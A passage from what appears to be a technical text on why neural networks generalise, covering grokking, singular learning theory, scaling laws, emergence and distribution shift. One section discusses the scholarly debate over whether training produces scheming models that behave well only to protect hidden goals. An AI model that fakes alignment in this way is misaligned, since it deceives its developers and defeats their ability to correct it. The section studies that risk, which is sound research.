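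There are 113² = 12,769 such sums, so the training set had about 3,800. Each answer takes 6.8 bits to store, or about 26,000 bits for the whole set. Memorising takes more storage with every added example, whereas the general method takes a fixed amount. Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that the general method also gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it, but that it takes longer to form. Their argument implies that below some amount of data, memorising should need smaller weights than the general method. Consistent with this, a network that had already grokked went back to memorising when they continued its training on a much smaller dataset.

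Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Kumar and colleagues (2023) produced grokking without it, in networks that began training in the lazy regime and later moved into the rich one. On either account, the function a network computes when it first fits its data can be a poor predictor of the function it will compute after further training. The known cases mostly involve many passes over a small dataset, so they are more relevant to fine-tuning than to single-pass pretraining.

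### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against simplicity. The learner weights each setting of the parameters in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that setting.

Classical statistics makes this easy by assuming that one setting is best and that the loss curves upward from it in every direction. As the number of examples n grows, the weight concentrates in a bell-shaped region around that setting, and each parameter adds a penalty of ½ ln n. Networks violate this assumption. For example, if the right slope for the network abx is zero, the squared loss is proportional to (ab)², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross. At the centre of the cross, the curvature is zero in every direction, so no bell shape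 fits however many examples there are.

Watanabe's theory handles such cases by measuring the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the loss is w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ is ¼. A bowl that is quadratic in all d dimensions has λ = d/2, and a parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many changes to its parameters barely affect the loss.

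A learner with n examples can hardly tell apart settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The settings near a solution that look as good as the best one have a volume of about n^(−λ), and the data give each of them a weight of about e^(−nL), where L is the loss. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the *free energy*:

F = nL + λ ln n

The learner puts most of its weight on the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 50 and a complex one has λ = 500, but the complex one's loss is 0.01 lower. The table compares the simple solution's disadvantage from its higher loss with the complex solution's disadvantage from its higher λ.

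| Examples | Simple solution: cost of higher loss, 0.01n | Complex solution: cost of higher λ, 450 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,145 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,181 |
| 600,000 | 6,000 | 5,987 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6,217 |

The simple solution is more probable until there are about 600,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds change roughly exponentially with the number of examples. With 590,000 examples, the odds favour the simple solution by a factor of about e⁸⁰, and with 610,000 they favour the complex one by about e¹⁰⁵.

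At the scale of pretraining, the same difference in λ matters much less. With a trillion tokens, it adds a penalty of about 12,400, which a difference in loss of about 0.00000001 per token is enough to outweigh. But two solutions that differ only on inputs outside the training distribution have equal losses, so the one with the lower λ keeps its advantage however much training data there is.

The theory also predicts that the Bayesian learner's excess risk is about λ/n if the model can represent the truth. With λ = 50 and 100,000 examples, this is 0.0005, whereas the classical formula for a bowl-shaped minimum with a million parameters would give 5. The blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues in roughly this sense that "overparametrized" networks are not really overparameterised.

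### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau and colleagues (2023) devised an estimate for the neighbourhood of one trained network. Software starts from the trained parameters and takes a random walk, made up of small gradient steps, random noise and a pull back towards the start. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the noise pushes the loss up. In flat directions the walk wanders freely at no cost. The estimate is

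(n/ln n) × (average loss on the walk − loss at the start)

With a million examples and an average rise of 0.002, the estimate of λ is 72,400 × 0.002, or about 145. The method recovered the right values in deep linear networks, for which theorists know λ exactly. Other networks usually have no known exact value to check the estimate against, and the result depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

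Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off or changed direction, although the loss curve showed little sign of these stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. Later it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In most stages the estimate rose as the loss fell, so the model became more complex as it improved.

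Wang and colleagues (2024) computed the coefficient for single attention heads and for particular kinds of text, and could use it to sort the heads by function. Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that in the Pythia models the estimated coefficient closely tracks how far the parameters can be compressed, which connects it to description-length bounds. The coefficient therefore carries information about a model's structure, but both studies measured existing models. Nobody has used the free energy to predict how a full-size language model will behave from its data and architecture.

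### Criticisms and replies

Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, although the Boolean experiments suggest that the two can agree closely. The comparisons with random guessing found large differences, and the limit on sharpness depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the free energy. Proponents reply that the estimates pick out meaningful stages in networks trained with ordinary optimisers. Chen and colleagues (2023) found some support in a toy model, where ordinary training moved from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones, as the Bayesian theory suggests. This evidence makes the analogy useful but does not establish that the free energy determines where training ends up.

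The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. Joar Skalse objected in a 2023 essay that in this limit a Bayesian learner succeeds as long as the truth has some prior probability, so the theory does not address the real puzzle of why learning succeeds with limited data. The trade-off above partly answers this objection, since it gives a prediction for 100,000 examples. But the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including how much prior probability each solution starts with, and with limited data these terms could determine which solution is preferred.

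Skalse's most important objection is that a low λ does not guarantee that a network computes a good function. It means only that many nearby parameter settings fit about equally well. Someone could design a network whose map from parameters to functions gives convoluted functions the most volume. Singular learning theory would describe that network just as well, but the network would generalise badly on ordinary tasks. Proponents can correctly answer that the theory accounts for the map, because λ is calculated from it. But this does not explain why useful functions have low λ in the networks people actually build. The experiments of Mingard and Teney and their colleagues address that question more directly.

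### Counting arguments for deceptive goals

The choice of measure is also central to a dispute about whether training is likely to produce AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a *counting argument* that it is. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, because doing so protects the goal from being changed. Far more goals would therefore lead to deceptive good behaviour than to sincere good behaviour. If training selects one of the goals that lead to good behaviour, it will probably select one that leads to deception.

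Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument. He does not think every goal deserves equal weight, but he thinks the number of such goals is a reason to take the possibility seriously. He estimated its probability at about 25% for models capable of such deception and trained with ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Nearly all functions that fit a training set do badly on the test set, yet trained networks usually do well. The Boolean experiment is a clear example. Their reply is a decisive objection to giving every function equal weight, which is also the assumption behind the average in the no-free-lunch theorem.

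This objection is weaker against other ways of counting. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had used counting arguments himself, replied that the count should run over programs or parameter settings. Many more of these compute a simple function than a complex one, so this count does not predict that networks will fail to generalise. Whether it predicts deception depends on what share of the programs or settings produce deceptive models, which cannot be inferred from the failure of the first count.

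A toy calculation shows how sensitive the odds of deception are to this. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive goals and one sincere one. With equal weights, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of deception. If each deceptive goal takes 30 more bits to specify than the sincere one, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the odds become about a million to one against deception. If the sincere goal takes 20 more bits instead, perhaps because human aims are hard to define, the odds become about a billion to one in favour. A measure that also penalises computing time would give deceptive models less weight, since they have to reason about their training as well as do the task. Carlsmith discusses both considerations and finds neither conclusive.

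Nobody has measured these quantities for real goals. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) have since developed a way to estimate the volume of parameter settings around a trained network that give the same behaviour, and they found smaller volumes around overfitted networks. Using this method to compare deceptive and sincere models with equal training loss would provide some data on the dispute, but it would leave out the effect of the optimiser.

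## What scaling laws predict, and what they do not

Developers forecast the loss of a full-size language model with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates loss to model size, data and compute. They train a series of small models, fit the formula to the models' losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. The formula contains no information about what a network has learned, and no one has yet forecast the loss of a full-size model from a measure of simplicity.

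### The formula and its constants

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the next-token loss in nats, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model, so it should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The last two terms correspond to the classical approximation error and estimation error.

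Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a probability of about one in seven for the right token. The example matches Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test its conclusions. Many people call the formula the Chinchilla law.

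Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that rounding the constants for publication had distorted the predictions. They also found that the original optimiser had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which the team has confirmed. The table gives the terms for the same model with each set of constants.

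| Constants | E | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Re-estimated | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The total predicted loss hardly changes, but the part due to limited data falls by half. Very different constants can fit the same losses, so the separate terms are less certain than their sum. The constants are also specific to one dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to losses on C4, another collection of web text, and got an E of about 1.87.

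### Dividing a training budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, recommended using most of any additional compute to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

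"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and recorded losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the method underestimated how well short runs perform. Most of Kaplan's models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

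DeepMind tested the scaling law directly by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the law's published constants give a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio is nearly constant when α and β are nearly equal. The re-estimated constants give a ratio of about 20, which DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Hoffmann's constants imply about 70, which contradicts the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper. The re-estimation therefore supports that paper's practical advice but corrects its formula.

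*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. With the re-estimated constants, a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 5 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about 50% more compute than training Chinchilla, but generating each word would take less than half as much. This is one reason the open models discussed earlier were trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

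### How far the fits extrapolate

Researchers still mostly fit the formula as Hoffmann's team did. They start an optimiser from a grid of initial guesses, minimise the errors in the logarithm of the loss while giving outliers little weight, and keep the best result. But a good fit to existing runs is a weak test. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute and tested it on runs with 50 times as much. The formula fitted the full dataset well, but its predictions for the held-out runs were clearly worse.

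Their alternative treats training as noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss and accounts for batch size. It predicted losses better than the Chinchilla law did for models with up to 2 billion parameters, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used for fitting.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published series of training runs. For each series, they looked for other scaling-law constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of compute used in the runs. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, even two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum gave compute estimates that differed by a factor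 of 75.

The spread is smaller when measured in loss. Near the floor, the curve is so flat that a small error in loss means a large error in compute. With the re-estimated constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.01 takes about 1.4 times the compute, and lowering it by 0.05 takes almost nine times. A scaling law can therefore predict loss to within a few percent and still be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a target loss.

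### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. If a developer has only U different tokens and makes R extra passes over them, Muennighoff and colleagues replace D with an effective number of tokens,

U · (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, for example, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over new text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. The formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful.

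In practice repetition can do harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens and found that the loss rose again after too many passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as if they were new and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

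P · R · N/U

where P is another fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to the text. Even with this one extra constant, the formula fitted hundreds of runs much better than the effective-token formula did. It also fitted Muennighoff's data better.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each formula predicted would be best. With 500 million tokens of text, doubling the compute made the Chinchilla formula's model worse, raising perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44. That model had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten passes over the text. Perplexity fell from 18.48 to 17.73 when they used a version of their own formula with four extra constants, which gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. This is better evidence for their formula than a close fit, since it predicted the best settings for a run that nobody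 had yet made.

A theoretical result suggests that R* is not a true constant. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows for linear regression that the useful number of passes grows with the size of the dataset, either logarithmically or as a power law, depending on the data.

The constants also depend on the training method. With the usual weight decay, Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to about 30 times as much weight decay, the loss fell steadily with size, as the solved regression models would suggest, and followed

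L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The exponent is three times Hoffmann's, although the fit rests on only four model sizes. And 3.43 is not the entropy of the text, because averaging the predictions of three separately trained models already gave a lower loss. A fitted floor is only the limit of one way of training on one set of data.

### Rival explanations of the power law

Four main accounts derive a power law from some property of the data or the network.

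Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from the dimension d of the surface on which the inputs lie. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a flat piece in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which gives α = 4/d. This prediction worked well when small networks were trained to imitate other networks whose input dimension the researchers controlled. For text, nobody knows d independently of the exponent. Hoffmann's exponent would imply a d of 12, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, which comes from a formula with no floor, would imply 53.

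Michaud and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to N, the missing skills add a loss proportional to N^(−α). A limited dataset contains enough examples only of the more common skills, and the same reasoning gives a data exponent of

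β = α/(α + 1)

This links the two exponents, so the theory can be tested against their fitted values. With the unrounded original constants, the predicted β is 0.25 and the fitted β is 0.28. With the re-estimated constants, the predicted β is 0.26 and the fitted β is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The re-estimated constants fit the data better but agree less well with the theory. The theory does hold in artificial tasks made of many separate problems, where networks learned each problem abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

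Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the size exponent by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions is about 1/m, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m. If depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³, which gives α ≈ 1/3, close to both fitted values. Liu and colleagues also found that loss falls roughly as 1/m in several families of open language models, but other things that change with width could also explain this. The argument does not give a data exponent.

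The last account uses the spectrum of a kernel, which is the list of variances that also determines the error in solved regression models. Suppose the ith direction has variance proportional to i^(−q) and contributes a share proportional to i^(−p) to the labels. A model restricted to N directions misses the rest, which add up to about N^(−(p−1)). Training on D examples reaches only about D^(1/q) directions. The exponents are therefore

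α = p − 1 and β = (p − 1)/q

Li and Maddison point out that the Chinchilla law approximates the risk in this model, apart from a term for the noise in training. They also cite evidence that the curvature of language models' losses has a power-law spectrum. But p and q can be adjusted to match any two exponents, so testing the account requires measuring them independently. When q equals p, the formula gives the same prediction as the skills account, so we cannot distinguish the two accounts from the exponents alone. A kernel with a fixed spectrum also does not account for feature learning.

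Three of these accounts attribute the exponent to a property of the data, and in two of them that property is itself a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks over graphs, where the data had no obvious power law, so a power law in the data is not always necessary. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

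### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a prediction. Its analysis covers models limited by data rather than by size or compute, and uses two measurements of the text.

The exponent ρ measures how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. Counts of token pairs show that the strongest correlation falls roughly as n^(−ρ). The exponent γ measures how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context length n grows, a decline described by n^(−γ).

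With P training tokens, random noise in the counts is about P^(−1/2), and weaker correlations are undetectable. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2ρ)). The uncertainty left at that distance determines the loss, which falls as

P^(−γ/(2ρ))

| Text | γ | ρ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
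| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, 100 times as much text should extend the usable context about 14 times and reduce the loss to 43% of its earlier value. To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-type and LLaMA-type transformers from scratch. The measured exponents matched the predictions within the margin of error for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and for all 8 points on the WikiText curve. When rescaled with the same two numbers, the loss curves for different context lengths also fell on a single curve.

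The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use any context within reach. The experiments supported this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, since the remaining loss fell faster than the rate given by the overall law. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks.

The agreement is impressive, but the forecast is not made entirely in advance, because γ was estimated from the losses of networks trained on the largest dataset. There are far too many possible contexts to estimate it by counting. Networks of different designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. In WikiText the correlations weaken in two stages, and ρ is taken from the first, which extends to about 32 tokens. The tests cover contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models use more than 100,000. The theory predicts only the exponent, and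 forecasting the loss itself would also require the constant that multiplies the power law.

The predicted exponents are well below Hoffmann's β, but the two are not directly comparable because Cagnetta and colleagues plot the loss without subtracting a floor, which makes the exponent of a fitted power law smaller.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

A scaling law can mislead if the learning rate suits some models in the series better than others, as Kaplan's schedule did. *Maximal update parameterisation* (μP) addresses one form of this problem, and its derivation shows how theory can guide a large training run.

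Each unit in a network sums m products of a weight and an input, where m is the width of the layer below. With random starting weights, these products partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √m. The changes from training do not cancel, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so the sum changes by about ηm. At a fixed learning rate, each step therefore has a larger effect as width grows, and training eventually becomes unstable. Making η proportional to 1/m in the hidden layers keeps the effect of a step constant. If a learning rate of 0.003 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives about 0.00009 at a width of 8,192.

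Other scalings can also keep training stable, but Simon and colleagues report that at infinite width, with any non-trivial scaling, the features either stay frozen, as in lazy training, or evolve. μP is the scaling that lets them evolve.

Yang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with widths from 128 to 8,192 on WikiText and confirmed that the best learning rate carries over from narrow to wide networks under μP, but not under the standard scheme. They then tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run, and the resulting model did better than the published model of the same size.

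The 1/m comes from a calculation, unlike the constants of the Chinchilla law, which were fitted to data. The calculation doesn't cover the length of training, which can still change the best learning rate, and researchers have needed separate rules for depth and batch size.

### From loss to task scores

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do, and models with lower loss are usually more capable. With the published constants, the scaling law predicts a loss only 0.05 lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Kim and colleagues found that methods they designed to lower the loss also improved results on three benchmarks by 9% on average.

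A modest improvement in loss need not improve task performance. In two of the three comparisons by Lovelace and colleagues, switching from the Chinchilla recommendation to the effective-token one lowered perplexity but slightly worsened the average result on 19 tasks. The differences are small and come from single runs.

According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems, but noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted models' average error on a set of tasks from their loss, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute needed to train those models.

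Average performance across tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results task by task and found regular, predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores were too noisy, stayed flat, got worse or changed direction. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. This does not contradict the result of Gadre and colleagues, because irregularities in single tasks can cancel in an average. But a successful forecast on one set of tasks is weak evidence that forecasts will succeed on another.

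On a multiple-choice test, a model's accuracy can fall even as its loss on the right answers improves. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.40. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 1.05, yet the model now picks the wrong answer. To forecast accuracy, a researcher must also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the average loss on web text contains little information about them.

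### Sudden gains

Wei and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities *emergent* because extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of the jumps in performance come from the choice of metric.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰, which goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. A score that requires the whole answer to be right therefore stays near zero and then jumps, even though p rises steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives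 partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic, the improvement looked much less sudden. They also produced apparent jumps in the performance of image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

This explains many of the reported jumps, but the strict metrics are still valid. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so users can see a sudden improvement. The smooth metric makes forecasting easier only if researchers also know how it relates to the rate of fully correct answers, which is harder to work out because errors in real answers are not independent.

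There is also evidence that some jumps persist when the metric changes. Du and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several tasks, models of different sizes scored at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The threshold remained with continuous metrics.

A smooth loss curve is weak evidence against sudden gains in single skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.00004, too little to notice in a curve that researchers fit to within about 0.01. If a network learns thousands of such skills at different times, the many small steps add up to what looks like a smooth curve, as they did in the artificial tasks of Michaud and colleagues. The formula for the average can then be accurate at every scale without predicting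 which skill the network will learn next. A developer worried about one rare ability has to measure it directly, and has no trend to extrapolate if smaller models score zero on every available metric.

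## Equal loss, different behaviour: language models on unfamiliar inputs

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss on text like its training text. Reizinger and colleagues point out that models with the lowest possible loss on such text can still behave differently on other prompts. They call behaviour that the loss does not determine *non-identifiable*.

Suppose that sums in Roman numerals, such as "XIV + IX =", make up one context in a billion. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.001, but the two models are identical on all other text. Their losses on these sums are 0.11 and 6.91, but their average losses over all text differ by less than 0.00000001. A user who tried ten of these sums would see the difference, but a test set of ten million contexts has only a 1% chance of containing even one, so the models would almost certainly get equal scores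 on it.

### Three case studies

In their first case study, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings such as aaabbb, with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow a matching rule (as many a's as b's) and an order rule (no a after a b). The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, so it never occurs in training, and the model's response to it doesn't affect the loss. The model can still follow the matching rule by adding bb.

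They trained two more versions on extra examples whose prompts broke the order rule. In one version the completions also broke the matching rule, and in the other they obeyed it. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Unfamiliar prompts completed by the matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that break the matching rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
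| Extra examples that obey the matching rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ slightly, and the version that obeyed the rule most often also had the lowest loss, but the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the usual error of a scaling-law fit. The result for ordinary training is the most informative. An untrained network scored zero, and the loss does not reward the matching rule on such prompts, so the 43.7% must come from the inductive bias.

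The second case study is a proof about in-context learning. In a standard theoretical model of text, each document has a hidden theme, and a language model that fits the text can infer the theme from a prompt, such as a list of people and their nationalities. Reizinger and colleagues construct another model that is identical except at the end of prompts in this format, where it gives the second most likely answer slightly more probability than the most likely one. This raises the loss by at most about 0.69 nats times the probability of the format, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If each example halves it, the increase for a prompt with 20 examples is less than a millionth of a nat. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. A bias towards simple functions would make training less likely to find a model with such a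 specific exception.

Two models that agree on every prompt can also behave differently after the same fine-tuning, because gradient descent changes parameters and different parameters can compute the same function. In the earlier example of the network abx, a training step at the same small learning rate changes the slope ab about 50 times as much when a = 10 and b = 0.1 as when a = b = 1.

Reizinger and colleagues' third case study draws on *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which uses artificial text generated from known rules so that the lowest possible loss can be calculated. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to this minimum. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations to recover a hidden part of a sentence's grammar.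 With ordinary training, the loss was 3.204 and the classifier's accuracy was 49.2%. A network they deliberately trained to transfer badly had a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 42.3%. A hypothetical model that represented each sentence only by the correct probabilities had the minimum loss, 3.196, and the worst accuracy, 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of ordinary training to flatness. Text is unpredictable, so the gradients on random batches do not vanish even when the loss is at its minimum. They prove that, for small learning rates, the noise in these gradients slowly moves the parameters towards minima where the loss curves less. On a similar task, the network that transferred badly had more than twice the total curvature of the ordinarily trained one. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that flatness causes better transfer. The networks also filled in blanks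 in artificial text, whereas most chatbots predict the next token of real text.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Models with nearly the same loss can behave differently even when nobody tries to make them differ. A random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. In the experiment with a's and b's, 20 ordinary runs with different seeds reached very similar losses, but the share of unfamiliar prompts they completed by the matching rule ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

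McCoy, Min and Linzen found a larger spread in 2019 with BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

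Broader measures seem to vary less between seeds. In 2025, van der Wal and colleagues pretrained small Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and most runs developed very similarly, with a few outliers. The two results are compatible if the seed matters mainly where the training examples do not determine the answer. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat pretraining, so they usually cannot measure the variation between seeds directly.

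### The classical bound for distribution shift

Classical theory has a guarantee for inputs from a new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for two-valued labels, every function h in a class H satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + d + λ

The source is the distribution of the training examples, and the target is the distribution in use. The divergence d is the largest difference between how often two functions in H disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single function in H can achieve.

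To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often on the target than on the source, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For the cook who serves only the two untasted kinds of oatmeal, H contains all 256 labellings. One of them is right everywhere, so λ is 0. Two labellings that differ on both untasted kinds and nowhere else disagree on a quarter of the source and all of the target, so d is 3/4. A model that is wrong about both untasted kinds has a source error of 1/4, so its bound is 1, which equals its true target error. A model that is right about every kind has a bound of 3/4, although its true target error is 0.

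A developer can't readily compute any of the three terms for a deployed language model:

- The source error is the share of wrong answers, but web text does not mark which answers are right. After pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, there is also no single source distribution.
- The divergence depends on prompts that users have not yet written. Even with a sample of them, networks that can fit random labels can also tell almost any two samples apart, so the estimate would be close to its maximum of 1.
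- λ requires correct answers to those same future prompts.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites the theorem to support its claim that statistical training guarantees good results only near the training distribution. The bound has to allow for the worst function in the class. Theorists have made more progress on particular kinds of distribution shift, where they can use what they know about transformers.

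### Inputs longer than any in training

*Length generalisation* means handling inputs longer than any in the training set. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when transformers can do this. They wrote programs in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer's layers. A program can compare each position with all earlier ones and combine the values it selects, but it can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also forbids arithmetic on positions, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input.

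"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, the task has a short RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs. This is a version of Occam's razor that measures simplicity by program length in RASP-L, a language suited to transformers.

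| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to length 60 |
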